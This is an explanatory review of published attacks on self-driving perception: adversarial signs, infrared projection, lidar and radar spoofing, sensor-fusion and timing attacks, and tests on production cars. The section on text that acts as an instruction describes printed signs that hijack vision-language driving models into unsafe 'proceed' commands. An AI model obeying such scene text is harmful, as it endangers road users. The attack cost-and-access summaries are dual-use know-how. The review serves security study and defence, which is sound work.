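More recent attacks redesign the whole face of a sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses an image generator to produce signs in a chosen visual style, which recognition systems then misread. The attack succeeded in an average of 83.3% of physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and sign types. It also misled the sign-recognition systems in two production cars.

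Attackers can target distance estimates as well as labels. Khan and colleagues' *SoK* includes depth estimation among the camera functions that published attacks target. A network can estimate distance from cues such as an object's apparent size. If a pattern made the network treat a car as a fifth shorter in the image than it is, the estimated distance would grow by a quarter, for example from 30 metres to 37.5, while the label and bounding box could still look right.

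Attackers can use light instead of stickers. A projector can put almost any pattern on a sign, but passers-by can see it. Near-infrared light is invisible to people, but many camera sensors detect it. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs and could choose how the signs were mislabeled, for example making a stop sign register as a speed limit. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in the best conditions, and the tests included a car moving at up to 30 km/h. The equipment cost less than $50 and took tens of seconds to set up.

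This attack works only if the camera has no infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues say that many carmakers leave the filter out because it costs money and makes the camera worse in low light. The attacker also needs to see the classifier's output scores while preparing the pattern, but not its weights. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a reprogrammable infrared display that an attacker can switch on and off, so the sign is normal when the display is off.

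Traffic lights are a tempting target because only cameras can read them. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reviews earlier work in which attackers added light that people cannot see to make the camera record a red signal. Turning green into red worked better than the reverse, so it is easier to cause a needless stop this way than to make a car run a red light.

### Text that acts as an instruction

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. DriveLM, for example, gives such a model pictures from six cameras, asks it a series of questions about the scene, and turns the answers into an action such as "stop" or "turn left". Using a vision-language model creates a new weakness, because the model may treat words on a sign or billboard as an instruction.

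Misleading text is a general problem for these models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark called SCAM, in which such text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average. In *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to control what a vehicle does. Their attack searches for wording and colours that work across many pictures of a scene, so the attacker does not need to know exactly what the camera will see.

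Against DriveLM running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of images, and in 81.9% of images that the search had not used. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate on new images was 51%. But InternVL produced the same wrong action in 33% of those images without any sign, so the signs raised the rate by about 18 percentage points.

A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In attempts to make GPT-4o drive on, signs with well-chosen words in plain lettering worked 66% of the time, while signs with a random phrase from the same list in optimised colours worked 58% of the time. Using both well-chosen words and optimised colours raised success to 84%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, which could make an attack less obvious to people nearby.

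Burbano and colleagues then printed the signs and tested them on a small robot car with another robot blocking its path, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often each model's command was to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The model had recognised the hazard, so better object detection alone would not have prevented the error.

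These figures describe commands, not crashes, and both models date from 2024. The attack was black-box, but the attacker knew the vehicle's task and the instructions its designers had given the model. A road vehicle might also have a separate braking system that overrides the model. Newer models are not necessarily safe, though. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models intended to represent those in wearable devices, and found that stronger reasoning did not reliably protect them from text in the scene. The attacks worked best when a model had to make a judgement or give directions, as a driving system does.

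A driving system cannot ignore text, because road signs contain it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) illustrates two opposite errors with edited street scenes. A model told to drive ahead turned right because a billboard read "TURN RIGHT". In another scene, it drove past a real "Road Closed" sign.

### Why lidar accepts a false echo

If a lidar pulse returns after a delay t and the speed of light is c, the distance to the object is

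d = c·t/2.

A lidar pulse reflected from a car 30 metres away returns after 200 billionths of a second. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 67 billionths, the lidar records a point at 10 metres instead. A basic lidar checks the light's wavelength, timing and strength but cannot identify which laser produced it, so a false pulse can replace the real echo if it is stronger.

To make a false object appear, the attacker must place many points in a convincing shape. The lidar assigns each point to the direction it is scanning at that moment, so the attacker can control only the point's distance. Building a shape therefore requires knowing exactly when the lidar will fire in each direction. An early attack avoided the need for this timing information by recording the lidar's pulses and sending them back, but the delay made false objects always appear farther away than the attacker's device.

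Hiding an object can require less precision. One method, which still needs exact timing, moves the object's points so close to the lidar that the sensor discards them. A simpler method does not require the attacker to know the lidar's firing pattern. The attacker sends pulses faster than the lidar does, so that a false pulse interferes with nearly every measurement in the targeted area. The points scatter to random distances, and the shape of the car or pedestrian disappears.

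### Nine lidars, old and new

Most earlier experiments used a single lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine models, including six newer designs. They injected more than 6,000 false points into the VLP-16, compared with about 200 in earlier attacks that assumed control over the shape the points formed. A nearby car produces about 2,000 points, so the attacker could imitate one realistically without exploiting any weakness in the detector.

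Of the lidars they tested for injection, the VLP-16 was also the only one that allowed such precise shapes. A related older model fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The newer lidars either randomly vary the time between pulses or use pulse fingerprinting, sending pairs of pulses with a changing gap and rejecting echoes whose gap does not match. Manufacturers added both features to prevent interference between lidars, not attacks.

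Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues used their measurements to simulate the attacks against several detectors.

| Lidar feature | Making a false car appear | Hiding a real car |
|---|---|---|
| Random firing times | Success fell from 80–100% to 16–34%, depending on the detector | Success fell by 35% on average |
| Pulse fingerprinting | Success fell by 3% on average | Success fell by 63% on average |

Fingerprinting protects unevenly because about 100 false points still match the gap by chance, which is enough for a sensitive detector to report a car but too few to hide a real one. In simulated driving at 40 km/h, a hiding attack that began 17 metres or more from a stopped car caused a crash in all ten trials with a lidar that used random firing times, but no crashes with the fingerprinted lidar.

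The detector's training data mattered as much as the lidar. When the lidar's firing times were random, one detector design still reported the false car in every test if it had been trained on nuScenes, but in only 10% of tests if it had been trained on data from the Chinese driving project Apollo. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so it was easy to fool with a false car but hard to make it miss a real one. The Apollo version had the opposite weakness. Designers face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms when they set a detector's threshold.

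### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Aiming a laser at a small sensor on a moving car is difficult, and in earlier tests the car went no faster than 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside system that tracked a car-mounted lidar from up to 110 metres away. On a closed, straight and flat road, they tried to hide a pedestrian from two newer lidars as the car approached at up to 60 km/h. Against the one that fingerprints its pulses, they used a stronger attack that requires knowing roughly when the lidar scans the target.

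The table shows the share of lidar frames at 60 km/h in which the detector missed the pedestrian, along with the misses in runs without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Random firing times: attacked | Not attacked | Fingerprinting: attacked | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
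| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The attack on the lidar with random firing times worked almost perfectly until the car was 20 metres away, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues give as the braking distance from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The success rate against the fingerprinted lidar overstates the attack's effect, because at 20 to 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. The test therefore shows no effect at that range, though it shows a clear one farther away.

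The car in these runs only recorded data. In a separate test, a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. A false wall made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h and stay still until the attack ended. The tests show that the laser can hide an object at road speed and that hiding an object can cause a collision, but no single test showed both. Sato and colleagues reported the weakness to five lidar suppliers and eight companies developing self-driving vehicles.

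### Making a vehicle mistake its own position

False lidar points can also make a vehicle miscalculate its position. Many systems estimate their movement by finding the shift that best lines up one lidar scan with the next. If a false wall moves one metre closer between scans, the software may calculate that the vehicle has moved one metre towards it.

Real buildings and kerbs normally outweigh such false evidence, so earlier attacks worked mainly in open areas with few features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made the attack work in cities and indoors by choosing wall shapes that all push the estimate in one direction and moving them steadily. The attacker has to know the route and the type of lidar. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that an error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, may be enough to take a car out of its lane.

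### False range and speed in radar

Most car radars send out a chirp, a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further. Khan and colleagues explain in *SoK* that the radar combines the outgoing and returning signals to find the difference between them, and calculates range and speed from it. If the frequency rises at a rate S and the difference is f, a stationary object's distance is

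d = c·f/(2·S).

Movement adds a shift of 2v/λ, where v is the speed at which the object approaches and λ is the wavelength. The radar compares successive chirps to separate this shift from the effect of distance.

An attacker who imitates the chirp can choose both the apparent distance and the apparent speed. Delaying the copy by 100 billionths of a second adds 15 metres to the distance. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, an extra frequency shift of about 5.1 kilohertz adds 10 metres per second to the speed. The distance and speed have to agree over time, because a tracker may reject a false car that seems to approach at 10 metres per second but stays 60 metres away.

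A radar's signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its power, while an attacker's signal, which travels only one way, falls to a quarter. A weak transmitter can therefore drown out the echo from a large vehicle. Matching the radar's chirp is harder than overpowering its echo. If the false signal's frequency changes at the wrong rate, the signal spreads across many distances and looks like noise, which may hide faint objects but does not create a clear false one.

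An object can mislead radar without transmitting anything. Metal surfaces that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box, send radio waves back towards their source, so a small reflector can return as strong an echo as a car. The radar measures the reflector's distance correctly, and the mistake is treating it as a vehicle. A fixed reflector returns the frequency shift of a stationary object, so it cannot imitate moving traffic by itself. Tilted or absorbent surfaces send little of the signal back to the radar and can make a real object too faint to detect.

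Khan and colleagues report that researchers have created phantom obstacles with false radar signals. The numbers above, however, are calculated from the physics of radar, so they show what an attacker could change but not how often an attack would succeed against a working car.

### Cost, access and knowledge

| Attack | Equipment | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a sign | Printed paper | The sign itself | The model's weights, or a similar model |
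| Near-infrared pattern | Less than $50 | A view of the sign | The model's output scores |
| Misleading text | A printed sign | Anywhere the camera can see | The vehicle's task and instructions, and a model to test on |
| False shape in lidar | Thousands of dollars | A view of the lidar | The exact firing pattern |
| Hiding an object from lidar | Thousands of dollars | A view of the lidar | The wavelength, plus rough scan timing if the lidar uses fingerprinting |
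| False radar signal | A radio transmitter | A position within the radar's view | The chirp's timing and rate of frequency change |
| Radar reflector | A shaped object | A position within the radar's view | How radio waves reflect at the radar's frequency |

Camera attacks are the cheapest but often require the most knowledge of the model. Hiding an object from lidar requires almost no knowledge of the detector, because the attack destroys the data before the detector receives it. The roadside system that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built cost about $2,300 in parts, plus more than $11,000 for laboratory instruments and a laptop. They say much cheaper equipment could replace the most expensive instrument, though building the system would still take considerable engineering skill.

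The success rates are not a fair way to rank the sensors because the studies measured different outcomes. Eykholt and colleagues counted wrong labels on cropped signs, Burbano and colleagues unsafe commands, and Sato, Suzuki and colleagues missed pedestrians. The attacks also differ in how long they last. A sticker can affect every passing car that uses a vulnerable model until someone removes it, while each roadside laser has to follow one lidar and keep hitting it as the car approaches.

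## Can a system that fuses several sensors still be deceived?

A system that fuses several sensors can still be deceived, although designers often count fusion as a defence. They assume that an attacker cannot deceive every sensor at once, so at least one will still supply correct data and the software will reject or outweigh the false reading. An attacker can defeat this defence by building one object that misleads every sensor, deceiving one sensor whose errors spoil the combined result, giving one sensor false data that match what another really measures, or corrupting the timing the software uses to combine the sensors' data.

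Researchers have attacked sensor fusion far less often than single sensors. Only seven of the 48 studies in the *SoK* review, which covers 2019 to 2025, attack fusion. Three of them do so through one sensor and four through several at once. Two of the seven target the vehicle's estimate of its own position, and the other five target object detection. Yet 16 of the 48 studies propose defences that rely on fusion, often without testing whether fusion would stop the attack they demonstrated.

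### One object that misleads every sensor

Cameras and lidar measure different things, but an object's shape affects both. Changing the surface moves the lidar points that reflect from it and alters its outline and shading in an image. *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, describes an earlier attack, MSF-ADV, that uses this to make a 3D-printed object invisible to camera and lidar detectors together. Software starts with an ordinary shape and repeatedly adjusts its surface to lower the detectors' confidence, penalizing changes that make the surface too rough to print or too different from the original. In the original 2021 tests, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against fusion software from open-source driving systems, and in simulation the car always hit the object.

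A printed shape like this has little effect on radar. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes how two small boards hid a real car from camera, radar and lidar. A printed pattern misled the camera's detector, and a metal surface deflected the radar waves so that too little energy returned. The boards also added lidar points and blocked others in places that mattered to the lidar's detector. In one test, drones held the boards near the car. In another, the boards were on the car, disguised as advertising. The table shows how often each sensor's detector found the car as a test vehicle approached it, from 30 metres away to 5.

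| Test | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drone test | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Boards carried by drones | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| Before the advertising test | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards disguised as advertising | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues counted the car as detected if any one sensor found it, which is the hardest rule for a hiding attack to beat. The drone version still hid the car in 90% of 351 frames. The attack depended on where the boards were placed, not simply on blocking the view. In a separate test on 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar, boards in optimised positions hid the car 94% of the time, while boards in random positions hid it 1% of the time.

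Zhu and colleagues had the advantage of knowing the detectors' internals, choosing the road and simulating the approach in advance. The test vehicle also drove at no more than 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). If a car needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, it needs about 6 metres from 32 km/h, so a system that first detected the obstacle at 10 metres might still stop in time. But between 10 and 5 metres the fused system missed the obstacle in 76% of frames, and a tracker may discard a few isolated detections as false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues fed the results into Apollo's planning software, the simulated car crashed in both scenes they tested.

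An attacker may not need to know a detector's internals. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used a language model to design pedestrian-like figures that detectors miss. The model edits a text description of the figure, and a generator turns the text into a 3D object. Software then adds the object to recorded camera images and simulates the lidar points it would return. The detectors' confidence scores guide each new edit, for up to 100 rounds. Li and colleagues tested each figure against two detectors, one using only the camera and one fusing camera and lidar.

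| What the search tried to defeat | Camera detector missed | Fusion detector missed | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an ordinary generated figure) | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

Figures designed to fool one detector did little to fool the other. A figure designed against the camera detector raised the fusion detector's miss rate by only 3 percentage points over an ordinary figure. When the search targeted both detectors, most figures escaped both, and the fusion detector did worse than the camera detector. The figures also escaped BEVFusion, a detector the search had never used, 98.7% of the time.

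Part of the 96% comes from a strict definition of a miss. A detection counted only if the fusion detector's box overlapped the figure's true 3D box by at least half. For a pedestrian 0.7 metres wide, a box of the right size that is just over 23 centimetres to one side would count as a miss, although a car would presumably still brake for it. The experiment also covered only 50 moments from ten scenes, with a new figure designed for each, and none of the figures was physically built. The attack hides the generated figure itself, so the results do not show that someone could hide a real pedestrian.

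Li and colleagues also compare their method with older attacks, but that comparison deserves little weight. For two of those attacks, the reported rate at which both detectors missed the object is higher than the rate at which the camera detector missed it, which is impossible.

### One sensor that spoils the combined result

In feature-level fusion, errors in the camera's features can contaminate the merged features even when the lidar data are correct. Cheng, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2023) by attacking only the camera, which contributes less than lidar to 3D detection in most such systems.

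A printed patch on the road was meant to hide any object near it, and a printed patch on an object was meant to hide only that object. Both were optimised against six fusion networks and, for comparison, BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. The table gives the mAP, in percent, with and without the road patch, and the fall in an object's confidence score when the patch was on the object.

| Network | No patch | Patch on road | Fall in score, patch on object |
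|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Peking University version) | 82.4 | 35.3 | 76% |
| BEVFusion (MIT version) | 88.6 | 55.3 | 69% |
| UVTR | 85.0 | 86.2 | 79% |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7 | 80.8 | 83% |
| TransFusion | 75.8 | 75.9 | 89% |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4 | 71.6 | 76% |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 51.9 | 51.4 | 90% |

The road patch sharply lowered the scores of both versions of BEVFusion and had almost no effect on the other networks. With the patch, the Peking University version scored lower than the camera-only network, so in that case fusion made the system easier to attack. BEVFusion may be vulnerable because it spreads image features along the camera's line of sight, so features from a patch on the road can end up where its map should show a pedestrian. Standard accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, since the MIT version scored highest without the patch.

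A patch on the object worked against all seven networks. Fusion helped only slightly. The object's score fell by 79% on average in the fusion networks and by 90% in the camera-only network. Correct lidar data from the same object did not outweigh the false camera features.

Cheng and colleagues assumed a stationary car, for example at a junction, and optimised the road patch for that scene. They also photographed a printed patch near pedestrians and substituted the photographs for the front camera's images in 30 recorded frames, keeping the original lidar data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. Reusing the lidar data was reasonable because a flat patch barely changes what lidar measures, but the experiment did not test a moving car or a whole driving system.

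Radar doesn't remove the problem either. In *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested five camera-radar systems on blurred camera images. An attacker might cause such blur by disturbing the camera's stabiliser. In preliminary results, all five systems got steadily worse as the blur increased.

### False lidar points that agree with the camera

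If an attacker adds a false car to the lidar data on an empty stretch of road, fusion software may reject it because the camera images show no car there. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues avoided this conflict in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) by putting the false points in line with a real car.

The frustum attack exploits the camera's inability to measure distance directly. The pixel where a point (X, Y, Z) appears depends only on the ratios X/Z and Y/Z. Multiplying all three coordinates by the same number changes the point's distance but not these ratios, so the pixel stays the same. The points that appear inside a car's box in the image therefore fill a pyramid that extends outwards from the camera. The attack is named after the part of this pyramid beyond the image plane, which is called a frustum. False lidar points anywhere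 inside the frustum line up with the camera's detection of the real car.

The false points can make the system report a second car, lose the real one, or place the real one at the wrong distance. Some fusion designs allow only one 3D object for each box in the image, so the false car replaces the real one. The vehicle may then brake hard unnecessarily if the false car is nearer than the real one, or brake too late if it is farther away.

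The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but doesn't need to know anything about the detector. Hallyburton and colleagues tested eight detection systems, three that use only lidar and five that fuse it with a camera, and found all of them vulnerable. The fusion systems included Apollo's, which uses late fusion, so keeping the channels separate did not prevent the attack. In a simulator, the attack also misled Apollo's tracker over successive frames and affected how the car drove. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the work, reports that three defences against false lidar points failed to detect the attack.

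An object's apparent size in the camera image gives one clue about its distance. Suppose a car 1.5 metres tall is 30 metres away and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. The car appears 50 pixels tall. If false points place it at 20 metres, that height implies a car only 1 metre tall, which software could reject. At 27 metres the implied height is 1.35 metres, which is plausible for a low car. A size check would therefore limit how far an attacker could shift the car's measured position, but would not rule out smaller shifts.

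Hallyburton and colleagues found that a random cluster of points worked about as well as a careful outline of a car, which makes the attack easier. But the cluster still has to be compact, with a typical spread of about 10 centimetres in distance, or less than a billionth of a second in the timing of the laser pulses. Newer lidars that vary their firing times scatter false points much more widely, and the 2021 experiments did not test the attack against them.

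### Real data from the wrong moment

Fusion also depends on combining measurements from the same moment. A camera may take 30 images a second while a lidar completes 10 scans, so the software has to decide which image belongs with which scan. It usually compares timestamps. For a camera image with timestamp t_C, it picks the lidar scan whose timestamp t_L is closest, and accepts the pair if

|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ,

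where τ is a fixed tolerance. The software does not check whether the image and the scan show the same scene.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu, which changes the timing of camera images and lidar scans but not their content. Suppose a lidar scan made at 100 milliseconds carries a false timestamp of 200 milliseconds. The software pairs it with the camera image from 200 milliseconds and calculates a time difference of zero, although the true difference is 100 milliseconds. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the old scan shows a stopped vehicle ahead 1.5 metres farther away than it now is.

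Delaying lidar by a single scan reduced the average precision for cars by up to 88.5%. Average precision falls when boxes are misplaced as well as when cars are missed, so this figure is not the share of cars that disappeared. In an example with a longer delay, many of the boxes moved to where the objects had been earlier, and only some objects went undetected. A 4-metre box shifted 1.5 metres along its length has an overlap (intersection over union) of only 45% with the true box, so under a 50% threshold it counts as both a miss and a false detection.

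Tracking depended more on the camera. Delaying the camera images by three frames reduced the tracking score by 73%. This score combines missed objects, false objects and cases where the tracker confuses one object with another. A system can therefore depend mainly on lidar for one task and on the camera for another, and an attacker can choose which sensor to disrupt.

Unlike a printed sign or a roadside laser, DejaVu requires access to the vehicle's internal network. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get in through unpatched software, an insecure update or the diagnostic port. The attacker could then disturb the sensors' shared clock, forge timestamps, or resend old messages while posing as a sensor. The standard protocol for synchronising clocks over a car's Ethernet network has no built-in cryptographic check on who sends the time. Shahriar and colleagues demonstrated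 the timing changes on a laboratory network. In simulated driving with Autoware, the attack caused collisions and braking for obstacles that were not there.

An attacker with that much access might be able to alter the sensor data directly. Changing only the timing is harder to notice, because each image and scan is genuine and looks normal by itself.

### Did the camera matter in the phantom experiment?

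Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, propose deceiving the camera and lidar with separate signals that agree. An infrared projector would create a false pedestrian or car in the camera's image, while a second device would inject lidar points at the matching position. They report that the attack succeeded in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%) and conclude that false agreement between sensors can defeat fusion.

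The researchers ran the test digitally, without building either device. They took the images and lidar points of cars and pedestrians from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and inserted them into other KITTI scenes. A detector based on PointPillars reported 176 of the 200 false cars and 166 of the 200 false pedestrians.

The results do not show that the false camera image contributed anything. PointPillars is a lidar network, and Hallyburton and colleagues list it among their lidar-only systems. Khan and Hasan describe a version that first attaches image features to each lidar point, but they do not identify the network that produces those features or explain how PointPillars uses them. If the detector used only the lidar points, it would probably have reported most of the false objects anyway, because the points came from real cars and pedestrians.

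Khan and Hasan report no tests in which they inserted only the lidar points, only the images, or both in positions that did not match. These comparisons could settle the question. If the lidar points alone had succeeded about 85% of the time, neither the camera nor the fusion step would have mattered. If success had depended on both being present and aligned, the experiment would have supported their conclusion.

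Khan and Hasan counted an attack as successful only if its confidence score was above 0.5, so the scores they call alarmingly high add little. Successful attacks averaged 0.56 for pedestrians, not far above the minimum, and 0.75 for cars.

The experiment also assumes that the physical attack works perfectly. *SoK*, by Khan, Hasan and a third researcher, includes an earlier version tested on a single scene and discusses what could go wrong. Sunlight and distance would weaken the projected image, a strong laser could saturate the camera, and an infrared filter could block most of the light. The two signals would also have to arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other while the car moved. The idea of making two sensors agree on a false object is sound in principle, but the frustum attack is better evidence for it than this experiment, even though it deceives only one sensor.

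### Where fusion makes an attack harder

Fusion often defeats an attacker who targets one sensor and ignores the others. When Hallyburton and colleagues injected false cars into lidar data without regard to what the camera saw, some fusion systems accepted fewer than 1% of them. Lidar-only systems were much easier to fool, especially with false cars close in front. The frustum attack gets past this protection only when it can line up a false car with a real object. On an empty road, the attacker would also have to deceive the camera.

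Yang and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulated driving data. An attack on a sequence of camera images reduced the mAP of BEVDet4D, a camera-only network, to zero. Under the same type of attack, DAL, a network that also uses lidar, still scored 20% for cars and 13% for pedestrians. Those scores are close to the 22% and 14% that a related camera-only network achieved without an attack. Yang and colleagues do not give DAL's scores without an attack, so it is unclear how much the attack lowered them. Attacking the camera and lidar together reduced DAL's scores to zero.

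The benefit of fusion depends on how evenly a system uses its sensors. Zhu and colleagues estimated this balance by changing one property of their boards at a time and measuring the effect on the fused system's confidence. They changed the colour pattern to affect the camera, the angle to affect radar and the position to affect lidar. The table shows each sensor's share of the total effect. In a cascaded design, one sensor's detections determine which parts of the other sensors' data the software examines.

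| System | Type of fusion | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Late | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 81% | 19% | Not used |
| Radarnet | Feature-level | 90% | Not used | 10% |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | Not used | 77% | 23% |
| LFusion | Feature-level | Not used | 31% | 69% |
| RRPN | Cascaded | Not used | 1% | 99% |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 19% | 72% | 9% |

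WBFusion, the only late-fusion system in the comparison, relied on its sensors almost equally. The others depended mostly on one sensor, so an attacker could concentrate on that one. RRPN has two sensors but, by this measure, gains almost no protection from the second. The shares are approximate, because moving a board also affects the camera and radar. Attacking a sensor with a small share can still be effective. The camera accounts for only 19% in BEVFusion, yet Cheng and colleagues badly damaged BEVFusion's results with a patch on the road. When Zhu and colleagues attacked all the sensors together, the six systems other than WBFusion detected the car in at most 10% of scenes.

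Adding a different type of sensor can stop an attack completely. Zhu and colleagues also tested an older attack, which puts a specially shaped object on a car's roof to hide the car from cameras and lidar. The camera detected the car in 1% of scenes and lidar in 51%, but radar detected it in every scene. Because their system accepted a detection from any sensor, the attack never succeeded.

That protection depends on trusting radar alone, so an attacker could also stop the vehicle with a false radar signal. If the system had required two of the three sensors to agree, it would have detected the car in only about half the scenes.

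## What has happened on real vehicles and roads?

Researchers have tested most attacks on perception using recorded data, simulators or open-source driving software. Far fewer experiments have used the cars people buy, whose software is secret. In the broadest test of such cars, most attacks on traffic signs failed. People have died in crashes where perception failed without any attack.

### Sign attacks on four production cars

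Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published hiding attacks on the camera systems that read road signs in four production cars (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). To keep the makers anonymous, they list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and say only that they tested four of them.

The three attacks were RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). All had already fooled some research models they were not designed against. This mattered because Wang and colleagues could not see inside the cars' software, so they computed each pattern against two public detectors and tested whether it also worked on the cars.

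Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, with one able to do both. These five pairs of car and sign, three attacks and two public detectors gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar research models, as first reported | Successful combinations on production cars |
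|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked. Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but that car still read the altered speed limit signs correctly. FTE failed every time, although it had the best record on research models and its inventors had reported fooling a production car with it.

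Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the failures. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code, but their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, when tested the same way.

The 6.67% is an average over combinations, so it doesn't measure a determined attacker's chance of success. Someone who wanted to attack a particular car model could buy or rent one, try several patterns and use whichever worked. Two of the six patterns worked every time against the vulnerable car's stop-sign recognition.

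The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars sold in the United States in 2023 that can read traffic signs. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. They also judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver at the right moment. If a stop sign is missing from the dashboard, the danger is much lower when the driver can see the real sign.

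### How a memory for signs changes the odds

Three of the four cars kept signs in memory after they were hidden. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. The three cars still treated the sign as present, and cleared a stop sign from the display only after passing that spot. Ordinary tracking software usually drops an object within about three seconds.

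This memory makes signs harder to hide and false signs easier to create. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed every time the car has a chance to detect it. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If the car has m independent chances and the attack succeeds with probability p at each, then

probability of hiding a real sign = pᵐ,

probability of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

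The results for ten chances are very uneven.

| Success at each chance | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |
| 99% | 90% | Almost always |

In effect, a car with this memory applies the "accept either" rule to successive moments instead of to two sensors.

The number of chances depends on speed. If the car can detect the sign from a distance d, travels at speed v and must see the sign for a time t before remembering it, then

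m = d/(v·t).

A car covering 30 metres at 30 miles per hour gets ten chances to detect the sign if each takes 0.22 seconds, but only about two if each takes a full second. At 5 miles per hour, the speed of the car-park tests, a car that needs a full second would get about 13. An attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would hide the sign throughout about 24% of that car's approaches at 5 miles per hour, but 79% at 30. The slow tests may therefore have made the cars look harder to fool than they would be in traffic.

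The 35% figure also depends on the ten chances being independent, but a sticker that fools the detector at 20 metres will probably fool it at 18, because the two images are so similar. If all ten chances succeeded or failed together, an attack with a 90% success rate would hide the sign 90% of the time. Real attacks are likely to fall between these two figures.

Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to reassess the older attacks in white-box tests. They measured how often each attack hid a printed stop sign at different distances. From those measurements they estimated its success rate against a car with a memory, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and a range of values for t.

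| Attack | Average success per frame | Success at its weakest distance | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign from the detector almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but the detector usually found it at close range. The attack was therefore of little use against a car that remembers signs it has detected.

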